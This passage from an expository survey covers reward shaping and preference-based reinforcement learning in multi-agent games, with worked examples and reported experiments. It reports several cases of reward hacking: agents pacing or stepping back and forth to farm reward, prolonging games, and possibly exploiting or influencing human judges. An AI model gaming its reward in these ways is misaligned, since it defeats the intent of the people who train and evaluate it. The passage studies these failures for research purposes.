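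Conditioning on the opponent looks like the better remedy because it keeps the old evidence. But it needs an estimate of how the opponent plays now, which is easy to get in self-play and much harder against a stranger. It also needs feedback on many more combinations, and the trainer has to judge the pair of moves just played rather than how good paper is in general. Neither Griffith and colleagues' decay nor Arumugam and colleagues' ratio was tested against a learning opponent in the reported experiments. Verma and Acar used two learners, but their agents sampled old experience, including approvals, uniformly and without correcting for changes in the partner.

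Even up-to-date feedback wouldn't be enough in a game like this. A trainer who always knows the best reply to the opponent's current play will steer the agent to rock, then to scissors once the opponent has switched to paper, then to paper once the opponent has switched to rock, and so on, as in naive self-play. This cycling is especially likely with TAMER, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction has a deterministic policy, which is easy to exploit. Advise has a related problem because it assumes that each state has one correct action, and no single action is correct at the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

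## Rewards designed by people

A person can decide beforehand which events deserve a reward, instead of rating an agent while it plays. Reward shaping means adding a designed reward F to the task's own reward R. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it by R alone. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) uses soccer to explain why this is useful. If the only reward comes with a goal, the learner has to work out which of the many earlier moves mattered, and in a large game that takes a very long time. A small reward for moving the ball forward would arrive much sooner.

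An agent may keep collecting the small rewards and never earn the large one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites the standard example, a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. The agent that paced up and down the three-cell corridor to earn praise exploited the same flaw.

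### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which stands for how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains on reaching a promising state and pays on leaving it. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

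[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If play goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing. If play ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses add the same constant to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

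Suppose the left cell of the corridor has potential 0, the middle cell 1 and the goal 0, there are no slips, and γ is 0.9. Stepping from left to middle gives a reward of 0.9, and stepping back gives a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the round trip has a total value of 0. When the trainer gave a reward of 1 for every step to the right and no penalty for going back, pacing back and forth forever was worth about 5.3.

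Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If the designer of a chess program uses the value of the player's remaining pieces as the potential and does not set it to zero when the game ends, the total reward depends on the final position. A draw with many pieces left may then be worth more than a win with few.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAT-MARL* that the bonus must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory, and turned the factory's written requirements into potentials. Their fullest scheme added 1 for a finished task and subtracted 0.1 for each step, 0.2 for each use of a machine, 0.1 for each attempt to leave the marked paths, 0.4 for each collision, and 1 for each violation of an emergency stop. Their bonuses used a discount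 factor of 1, while most of their agents used 0.95. They judged that this made little practical difference in their factory, but a mismatch can make the wrong behaviour more rewarding. If the middle cell of the corridor has potential 10 and the bonuses are computed without discounting, a step right adds 10 and a step back subtracts 10. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the round trip is worth 10 − 9 = 1. Pacing forever is again worth 5.3, compared with 1.9 for walking to the goal.

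How much shaping helps depends on the potential. The ideal potential is each state's true value under the best policy. In the corridor without slips, this is 0.9 for the left cell and 1 for the middle one. The task's reward and the bonus then add up to 0 for a step right from either cell, and to −0.19 for a step back from the middle. These sums are the advantages of the actions, which is also what a trainer's approval measures under COACH's assumptions. An agent could then play perfectly by looking only one step ahead. Anyone who knew these values would already have solved the task, so designers use rough substitutes such as the distance to the goal.

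### The same bonus with several players

Lu and colleagues proved that the guarantee also holds for Markov games with any number of players and any rewards. Each player i has its own potential Φᵢ, which is again 0 in final states, and receives a bonus of γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s). These bonuses don't change the game's Nash equilibria.

The equilibria stay the same because the bonuses again cancel, leaving a change of −Φᵢ(s₀) in player i's expected total whatever policies the players follow. A player therefore gains exactly as much from switching policy as before. Lu and colleagues argue state by state that all of player i's action values in state s fall by Φᵢ(s), so the differences between them stay the same. Because the gains from switching are unchanged, so is the Nash gap of every set of policies, which is a stronger property than keeping the equilibria. The designer can also shape only one player's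 rewards in a zero-sum game. The players' rewards at each step then no longer sum to zero, but the equilibria do not change.

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a bonus on moves between states doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some game in which it changes the equilibria. Their proof builds a game with three states, in which Player 1 can go straight from the first state to the third or take a detour through the second. Suppose the bonuses total 1 more for the detour than for going straight, while the task's own reward is 0.5 for going straight and 0 for the detour. Player 1 should go straight, but the bonuses make the detour better by 0.5. The other players' actions have no effect, so this is really a single-agent counterexample. People sometimes read too much into the result. Bahrpeyma stresses, about the single-agent version, that no other form is safe in every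 environment, so a different bonus may still be harmless in a particular one.

A designer can even revise the potentials during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if each step uses the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it reached the new state:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later. According to Bahrpeyma, if the program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the latest potential makes the bonus valid again, although the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes.

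In competitive games, approval that was right against an earlier opponent can make a losing move look good against the current one. The main attraction of potentials in these games is that an outdated one may slow learning but doesn't change the equilibria.

### Which equilibrium, and how soon

Keeping the set of equilibria is less useful when there are several, because agents may still learn a worse one. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both go after it, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than three quarters of the time, so hare is the safer choice. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices are noisy tend to settle on the safer ("risk-dominant")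 equilibrium instead of the one that pays more. The theorem doesn't prevent this, since both outcomes are equilibria with and without the bonuses.

The learners may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points to impossibility results showing that no learning rule that ignores the other players' payoffs converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Adding a bonus that leaves the equilibria unchanged doesn't remove this limitation.

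Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting every estimate in state s at Φ(s) instead of 0. This holds if the agent chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most do. An agent learning alone reaches the same optimum from any starting estimates, given enough exploration. When several agents learn at once, early differences in one agent's play change what the others learn to expect, so different starting estimates can lead to different equilibria. This may be why Ritz and colleagues say that shaping can raise or lower performance, depending on the task and the designer's choice of potential.

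It is also uncertain whether potential-based shaping speeds up learning. Lu and colleagues recommend a potential close to each player's equilibrium value but don't test this experimentally. In a general-sum game, different equilibria can give the same state different values, so a designer who follows this advice has to pick an equilibrium first. This problem doesn't arise with a single agent, because all optimal policies share the same values.

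### Bonuses that change the game

A potential depends only on the state. In a game with a single state that ends after one move, a potential-based bonus is therefore −Φ(s) for every action, so it can't favor one action over another. A designer who wants to encourage a particular move has to reward the move itself. Many practical rewards depend on the action in this way, including the penalties that Chung and colleagues added in Battlesnake, and their effects in a game can be surprising.

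In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the opponent gets the reverse. At the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Now suppose a designer who wants to see more heads from the row player adds 0.5 whenever that player shows heads:

| Row player's move | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
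| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |

If the opponent plays heads with probability q, heads is worth 1.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = 2q − 0.5 to the row player, and tails is worth 1 − 2q. At equilibrium the row player must be indifferent between them, since otherwise it would always play the better one and the opponent would exploit that. The two values are equal when q = 0.375. The opponent's payoffs haven't changed, so it is indifferent only if the row player still plays heads half the time.

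The bonus therefore doesn't change how the row player, who receives it, plays, but it moves the opponent from 50% heads to 37.5%. If the row player were the only learner and the opponent were fixed at 50%, the row player would respond to the bonus by playing heads every time.

Under the original payoffs, the bonus also makes the opponent easier to exploit. Always playing tails against someone who plays heads 37.5% of the time wins an average of 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 per round, so the opponent's exploitability rises from 0 to 0.25. The row player's exploitability doesn't change. A bonus above 2 does make the row player show heads more often, because heads is then the better move whatever the opponent does. But the opponent responds by always showing tails, so the row player loses every round while collecting the bonus.

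In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer who wants cooperation can get it by changing the rewards. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Suppose the designer instead gives each player the sum of both rewards. A player facing a cooperator then gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

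That choice makes sense for someone who owns both agents and cares about their total payoff. But the players now form a team and learn a solution to a different game. Under the original payoffs, each of the two cooperators could gain 2 by defecting, so the Nash gap is 4, and an agent trained this way would get 0 against a stranger who defects.

Sharing rewards only partially can also go wrong. If each player gets its own reward plus a fraction w of the other's, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when w is below ¼, and mutual cooperation is the only one when w is above ⅔. Between these values, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. The game then has equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, which the designer probably didn't intend.

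### Tactical rules in Connect Four

Controlled tests of designed rewards in competitive games are rare, but *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Connect Four, where two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and the first to line up four wins. The extra rewards came from a program with fixed tactical rules, not from a person watching the agent. The program gave the agent 0.8 for a move that set up a fork, 0.6 for a single threat and 0.3 for a necessary block, and penalized it for missing a win or a block.

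Luan and colleagues trained a small neural network with the end-of-game reward alone, with the rule-based reward added, and with the rule-based reward added but its sign reversed. Each training run consisted of 100 updates of 200 games. They repeated all three conditions with three random seeds, and then had every trained network play 60 games against three opponents. These are the wins:

| Training seed | End-of-game reward alone | With rule-based reward | With its sign reversed |
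| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| Second | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Third | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Total of 180 | 103 | 84 | 5 |

All 60 games in a cell come from the same trained network, so each condition has only three independent runs, not 180 independent observations. Luan and colleagues therefore compare the conditions seed by seed with a sign test, which calculates how often coin tosses would agree at least as well as the seeds do. Three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so with three seeds the p-value can't be below 0.25, however large the effect. It would take six seeds in full agreement to get below 0.05.

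The reversed reward did worse than both alternatives with every seed, which gives the minimum possible p-value of 0.25, but a drop from 103 wins to 5 is hard to explain by luck. The drop from 103 to 84 is much less convincing, since results got worse with two seeds and stayed level with one, giving a p-value of 0.5. The learner clearly responds to the extra reward, but there is no sign that the reward helps, and whether it does harm is an open question.

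Agents in the reversed condition may have collapsed because they prolonged their games and kept collecting rewards for bad moves, much like the agent in the corridor. Their training produced an average of about 11 samples per game, compared with about 7 in the other two conditions. It is harder to explain why the unreversed reward didn't help. One possible reason is that the rules counted a move as a block if the disc landed in a threatened column, even when the opponent could win somewhere else on the next turn.

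An earlier experiment by the same group had a different result. Agents won 48 of 150 games with the end-of-game reward alone, 56 with the rules, and 58 with the rules reversed. But each agent had trained on only 20 games, probably too few for the reward to help or hurt.

In other Connect Four runs, a language model supplied the extra reward, but much of it never reached the agent. The model had scored 9,954 combinations of position, move and player in advance. During training, the program looked up each of the agent's moves in this list and added nothing if there was no exact match. In the first full set of runs, it found a match for 34% of lookups when the agent used a conventional network and 43% when the agent was built on a language model. In an early run with only 74 usable entries, the figure was 2.5%. In another run, about 20% of lookups found a match, but most matches had a score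 of 0, so only 0.93% of lookups produced any reward.

The model also got some scores wrong, giving positive ones to 556 of the 3,444 avoidable mistakes identified by a corrected set of rules. When Luan and colleagues retested conventional networks from ten seeds, those trained with the list and those trained without it each won 133 games out of 200. This is weak evidence that dense rewards are useless in Connect Four, because about two thirds of the lookups had returned no score.

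### Styles that a person sets at run time

So far, any change in how the agent plays has been a side effect. At Sony, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, designed rewards to change how an agent plays, and left the choice of style to whoever uses it after training. The reward is

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

Each rᵢ rewards a style, such as saving fuel or fighting at close range, and θᵢ is its weight. At the start of every training episode, the program draws new weights at random and feeds them to the network along with the state. The network therefore learns a family of policies, and a person later picks one by setting the weights, without retraining.

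In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, adjusting the weights for saving fuel and tyres could delay a pit stop by as much as 60%, but the most careful settings added two to three seconds per lap. In Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the player fights machines, a single network learned 18 styles. When asked to change weapons, it switched in under a second on average. Strong requests can reduce the win rate, though, which fell from nearly 100% to about 40% as the weight on close combat went up.

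The designers still had to choose carefully what to reward. For one group of styles, they rewarded the agent for removing parts from a machine, whether it detached or destroyed them. The agent learned to blow off several parts at once with explosives, which Capobianco and colleagues call a crude strategy.

Aggressiveness in Gran Turismo is the style most relevant to competition. A person sets two distances, up to 2 metres lengthways and up to 1 metre sideways, and the agent receives a penalty whenever another car is closer than these distances. If the sideways setting is 0.75 metres and the sideways gap is 0.5 metres, the sideways part of the penalty is 0.25. In races between five cars, agents with smaller sideways settings overtook more often when they started behind, lost fewer places when they started in front, and won more races from both positions, but they also collided more.

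None of these style rewards has the potential-based form, because that form would leave the best policy unchanged and these rewards are meant to change it. Each setting therefore defines a different game, and, as in matching pennies, changing one driver's reward may change the best replies of the others. During training, all the cars in a race shared the same settings, so an aggressive agent had practised against equally aggressive rivals. The tests mixed different settings, with rivals at 0.5 or 0.75 metres sideways, but they measured wins, overtaking and collisions. Capobianco and colleagues don't report training a challenger to exploit a given style, so it isn't known whether an aggressive setting makes an agent easy to bait.

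### Learning the dense reward automatically

Abboud and Gal (2026) try to shape rewards without a human designer. Their method, *ARMS* (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems), starts from the task's own sparse reward and trains a network to produce a dense one. It compares pairs of recorded stretches of play and adjusts the network so that its rewards add up to more for the stretch that earned more of the sparse reward. Agents train on the new reward and produce new recordings, and the cycle repeats. Rewards are learned from human comparisons in much the same way, except that people judge which stretch is better.

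ARMS replaces the original reward rather than adding to it, so the cancelling argument doesn't apply. Abboud and Gal instead consider a new reward that, with the other agents' policies fixed, ranks every possible course of play for each agent in the same order as the old one. They prove that every agent then has the same best replies under both rewards, so the game has the same Nash equilibria.

The proof assumes that both the environment and the other agents' actions are deterministic. These assumptions matter because a ranking shows which outcome is better but not by how much. For example, suppose a player can choose a safe move worth 1 or a risky move worth 3 or 0, depending on what the opponent does. If the opponent chooses at random with equal odds, the risky move is better because it is worth 1.5 on average. If the safe move were worth 2 instead, the three outcomes would keep the same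 order, but the safe move would be better. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to games like matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, in which players have to randomise at equilibrium. Lu and colleagues' theorem has no such restriction.

In practice, the learned reward also matches the original ranking only approximately. Its input is a single agent's local view and action, and Abboud and Gal train it on stretches of just 16 steps. They use the theorem to guide their design and don't claim that their trained network satisfies it.

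Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a cooperative task in which 8, 16 or 32 agents find their way to a series of goals on a crowded grid without blocking each other. The original reward gave agents a small amount for each step along a planned path, and they made it sparse by delivering it only every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, unshaped agents collected an average of 1,213 units of the original reward over ten seeds by the end of training. Agents with a potential based on distance collected 1,307, and agents with ARMS collected 2,156. ARMS had no advantage when the original reward arrived at every step.

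These totals are misleading, however. Abboud and Gal also counted the goals that ARMS agents reached under the same training settings, and all 16 agents together reached only about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps. The agents had learned to step back and forth on the path and collect the reward for every other step. More random exploration during training raised the figure to about eight goals per episode. With this setting, ARMS agents also collided less on unfamiliar maps than the others did, about 2.0 times per step compared with 2.9 for unshaped agents. But the goal counts cover only agents trained with ARMS, so it isn't clear how many goals the unshaped agents reached.

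## Comparisons between recorded games

ARMS uses the task's own sparse reward to determine which of two recorded stretches of play is better. If there is no such reward, a person can watch both recordings and choose the better one. This is called preference feedback, and people can give it without playing well, reacting in time or giving numerical scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose it for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body.

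According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced preference-based RL in 2011. Christiano and colleagues later made it work with deep neural networks, and most research since then starts from their procedure.

### From choices to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent plays, and a standard RL algorithm trains it to collect as much reward as possible, as predicted by a reward model. In the second, the program shows a person pairs of 1- to 2-second clips from that play, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says they can't be compared. In the third, the program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far, except the pairs the person couldn't compare.

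The reward model predicts a reward for each step, but the person only chooses between whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the totals are equal, it is 50%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

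The program trains the reward model by minimising

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the person made)

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for one clip and 1 for the other, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks the first clip and 1.31 when they pick the second. Training raises the chosen clip's total relative to the other's. An answer of "equal" counts as half a choice for each clip.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is much better, but the formula gives such errors almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, so a single slip can't distort the rewards much. The formula also can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Any single reward has this limitation, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid.

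Only the difference between the totals matters. If the model adds 1 to the reward of every step, clips of equal length keep the same difference, so no amount of comparing can reveal the error. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that such a shift doesn't affect which policy is best, but this holds only if every game lasts the same number of steps. In a game that can end early, an extra 1 per step pays the agent for dragging it out. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero and removed early endings from their tasks. (They removed them for another reason: an episode that stops when the robot falls over tells the agent that falling is bad, even if no person has said so.)

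### What a few hours of judging can teach

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from their agents and hired contractors to compare pairs of clips. The contractors first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They spent 3 to 5 seconds on each pair and between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task, and judged less than 1% of the agents' experience.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On one task, human answers worked clearly better than a simulated teacher's, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. Agents learned a good deal in most of the games but couldn't get past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips are hard to understand. In the driving game Enduro,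 they outperformed agents trained on the real score with the same algorithm, because people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car. Small differences mean little, because each human result comes from a single training run.

The method also worked for a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In this case, though, the researchers made the comparisons themselves.

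"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested replacing comparisons between clips with the exact total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

The other experiment collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and agents exploited what it had missed. In Pong, some learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The opponent in Pong is a fixed program, so only the agent's own improvement made the early clips unrepresentative. If the opponent were also learning, the clips would probably go out of date sooner.

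Kaufmann and colleagues describe how the method then spread to language models, image generation and robotics. They also describe a dispute about whether it makes agents safer, since an agent may learn to exploit errors in people's judgement or to influence the people who judge it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based RL, uses the same Bradley-Terry predictor and notes that reward learning may suffer if real people make different errors from those the formula assumes.

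More recent work also learns from feedback other than a choice between two clips. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts the scores that people give in real time into comparisons and trains a separate reward model for each person. A second version has these models vote on each pair and trains a final model on the results. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep the pairs that people can't compare, because that answer is useful when a task has several objectives and each clip is better on a different one. However, no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

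### One answer for each player

In a game, the better clip for one player may be the worse one for another. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 work on preference data gives each player a separate label, apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each player's own rewards. (This is different from judging how much each agent contributed, for which Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give every team member its own judge.)

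Suppose one recording of the prisoner's dilemma shows both players cooperating, for a payoff of 3 each, and a second shows player 1 defecting while player 2 cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively. The formula gives an 88% chance that the second recording is labelled better for player 1, and a 5% chance that it is labelled better for player 2. With a single label based on the players' combined payoff, the second recording would be labelled better 27% of the time, and the label would not show that the two players' preferences conflict.

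Comparisons between recorded games can remain valid when an opponent changes, unlike live approval, because a recording shows every player's moves. A reward model that takes all the players' actions as input can therefore still be trained on old comparisons. But it has no data on combinations of moves that no recording contains, which is a more serious problem in a game than for a single agent.

### Why records of good play aren't enough

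In each of two zero-sum games, the row player chooses a1 or a2 and the column player chooses b1 or b2.

| Moves | Row player's payoff in Game 1 | Row player's payoff in Game 2 | In the records? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1, b1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| a1, b2 | 1 | −1 | No |
| a2, b1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| a2, b2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Games 1 and 2 are the two versions of rock-paper-scissors without scissors that can't be distinguished from recordings of draws. The only equilibrium is a1 against b1 in Game 1 and a2 against b2 in Game 2, because a player who switches alone loses 1.

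The recordings contain the equilibrium of both games, but both players' totals are 0 in every recording, so every label in both games is random, with either outcome equally likely. A learner must therefore give the same answer for both games, however many labels it gets.

Suppose its answer is that the row player chooses a1 with probability p and the column player chooses b1 with probability q. In Game 1, the row player's best reply is a1, which earns 1 − q. The column player's best reply is b1, which holds the row player to −(1 − p). The Nash gap is the difference between these two values:

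Nash gap in Game 1 = (1 − q) + (1 − p) = 2 − p − q

In Game 2, the best replies are a2, which earns q, and b2, which holds the row player to −p:

Nash gap in Game 2 = p + q

The two gaps always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The learner can do no better than to hedge by having both players toss a coin, which makes the gap exactly 1 in both games. Zhang and colleagues prove their negative result with the same pair of games on a scale from 0 to 1, where the bound is 0.5.

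A single agent can avoid this problem by cautiously assuming that anything missing from the data is bad and keeping to the best behaviour it has seen. If the data cover the optimal policy, the agent loses nothing, because nothing it avoids is better. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves a guarantee of this kind for preference data. In a zero-sum game, an unseen outcome that is bad for one player is good for the other, so the same assumption can't be cautious for both. To recognise an equilibrium, a learner has to know what each player would get by deviating from it.

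### How much the records have to cover

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out which data are enough when the records include the actual rewards. They compare three conditions, to which Zhang and colleagues give the following names:

- Single-policy coverage means that the data include everything that happens when all players follow some Nash equilibrium.
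- Unilateral coverage means that the data also include everything that happens when any one player does something else and the others keep to that equilibrium.
- Uniform coverage means that the data include every combination of actions in every state.

Suppose four players each choose one of ten actions once, and at equilibrium each always makes the same choice. Single-policy coverage then requires only 1 combination of actions, the equilibrium one. Unilateral coverage requires 37, because it adds the 36 combinations in which one of the four players switches to one of nine other actions. Uniform coverage requires all 10,000.

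Recording just one of the missing pairs would be enough to tell Game 1 from Game 2, but Cui and Du show that leaving out a single deviation can be fatal in other games. In their example, the row player gets 0.25 for a1 against b1, 0.5 for a1 against b2 and 0.75 for a2 against b2, and the data contain all three. Only a2 against b1 is missing. If it pays 0, the equilibrium is a1 against b1. If it pays 1, the equilibrium is a2 against b2. No answer has a Nash gap below 0.25 in both cases. From examples like this, they conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough in general. (A learner that already knows the rules of its game may of course need less.)

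Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is also enough when the data contain only preferences. Their algorithm, in outline, has four steps:

1. It uses the labels to work out a range of plausible rewards for each player.
2. For every possible set of policies, it calculates a deliberately high estimate of the Nash gap. This estimate combines the highest plausible value of each player's best reply with the lowest plausible value of what the player gets now.
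3. For the equilibrium, this estimate is close to zero. The true gap there is zero, and the estimate depends only on the equilibrium and one-player deviations from it, which the data cover.
4. The algorithm picks the policies with the lowest estimate. Their estimate can't be higher than the equilibrium's, and their true gap can't be higher than their own estimate, so it is close to zero too.

Step 3 fails if the only data are the two draws from Games 1 and 2. If payoffs can be anything from −1 to 1, each player might gain 1 by leaving either recorded pair. Both pairs then have an estimate of 2, so the algorithm can't choose between them.

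The proof requires every label to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and rewards and transitions to be linear functions of known features. It measures coverage by the differences between the recordings in each pair, so a deviation that is paired only with recordings just like it provides no information for training the reward model. If the proportions of the data stay the same, the bound on the Nash gap shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

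The theorem is harder to use in practice because the algorithm has to search all possible policies, which is far too slow for anything but tiny games. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) also criticises the condition as circular. It depends on the equilibrium the learner is trying to find, so it is hard to check whether a data set meets it. That paper instead measures coverage relative to a known reference policy. Someone collecting recordings for people to judge can include games in which a strong player meets weak and strange opponents, since they can't aim for deviations from an unknown equilibrium.

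### Testing varied data with a simulated teacher

Zhang and colleagues also built a faster, approximate method and tested it on four tasks. It first trains a reward model on the labels, then trains agents on the predicted rewards without further play in the real environment. They made two additions to this basic procedure.

The first addition by Zhang and colleagues is a penalty on the squared difference between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps, which smooths the rewards over time. They added it because reward models often assign nearly all the reward to a few steps, and agents find such sparse rewards hard to learn from. The labels don't prevent this because they depend only on totals, so rewards of 0, 0 and 3 fit them as well as rewards of 1, 1 and 1.

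The second keeps agents close to the data. A separate network learns to imitate the recorded behaviour, and each agent receives an extra reward of β log π_b, where π_b is the probability that this network assigns to the agent's action and β sets the strength. Actions that the recorded players rarely took therefore lower the agent's reward, which stops it from pursuing high predicted rewards in situations missing from the reward model's training data.

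Three of the tasks need teamwork. In Spread, agents each have to cover a different landmark without colliding. In Reference, two agents have to reach landmarks, but each knows only the other's target. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen. Zhang and colleagues recorded experts, half-trained "rookies", teams of experts with one rookie, and agents that acted at random, and mixed the recordings in four ways. The middle columns give the parts of each mix, and the last three give the average return of the trained agents, for which higher is better:

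| Data set | Experts | Experts with one rookie | Rookies | Random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 239 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 222 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3 |

In Overcooked, the data set with only expert play gave a return of 3, and replacing some of that play with worse play raised the return to 239. A second learning algorithm showed almost the same pattern, rising from 1 to 239, while a third did badly on every mix. The result for Mix-Expert is very uncertain because its standard deviation, 55, is larger than its mean. In Spread, the mix made no difference.

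In the fourth task, Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. Unlike in the first three tasks, the share of expert play mattered more than variety, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the precise movements the task requires.

This is good evidence that preference learning needs bad play as well as good, but weaker evidence for the theory about deviations. If all the recordings show experts, most comparisons are between games that went about equally well, so their labels are nearly random. This would be just as much of a problem with a single agent. In Reference, adding some random play fully solved the problem, without teams in which only one player deviated. Overcooked fits the theory better, because the largest improvement came when those teams were added. But they were also the only recordings of intermediate skill in that mix, which may be why they helped.

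The experiments also involved no competition between learners. In Tag, predators chase prey, but Zhang and colleagues trained the prey in advance and then fixed its policy, which made it part of the environment for the team of predators. Zhang and colleagues report returns, not Nash gaps. In the practical method, each agent's predicted reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action. This can work for a team, but in rock-paper-scissors such a model would have to give paper the same reward against rock as against scissors.

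A program, rather than human judges, produced the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true returns, so the errors in the labels were exactly the kind that fit the reward model's assumptions.

Tests of the two additions suggest that the imitation term, which keeps agents close to the data, matters more than smoothing. Without the imitation term, agents scored 0 in Overcooked and about 4 in Tag. With its weight, β, set to 10, they scored 239 and 29. Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference, but agents did slightly better without it in the other two tasks. The experiments don't test agents that imitate the recordings and ignore the preferences, which would be a useful comparison because imitation has such a large effect.

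### Learning without a reward model

Training a reward model first and agents second leaves room for errors to build up. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, skip the reward model and learn action values directly from comparisons. This is possible because action values already imply the rewards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

In the three-cell corridor without slips, stepping right from the left cell has an action value of 0.9 and leads to a cell worth 1. With γ at 0.9, the implied reward is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is correct. O-MAPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the action values until they predict the labels. (It uses a "soft" version of the values that also favours staying close to the recorded behaviour.)

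The number of joint actions grows too fast with team size to give each one its own value, so O-MAPL computes the team's value as a weighted sum of the agents' individual values. Bui and colleagues prove that the fitting problem then has no false optima in the agents' values or in the weights, but that this guarantee is lost if a deeper network combines the values. Each agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high value for the team.

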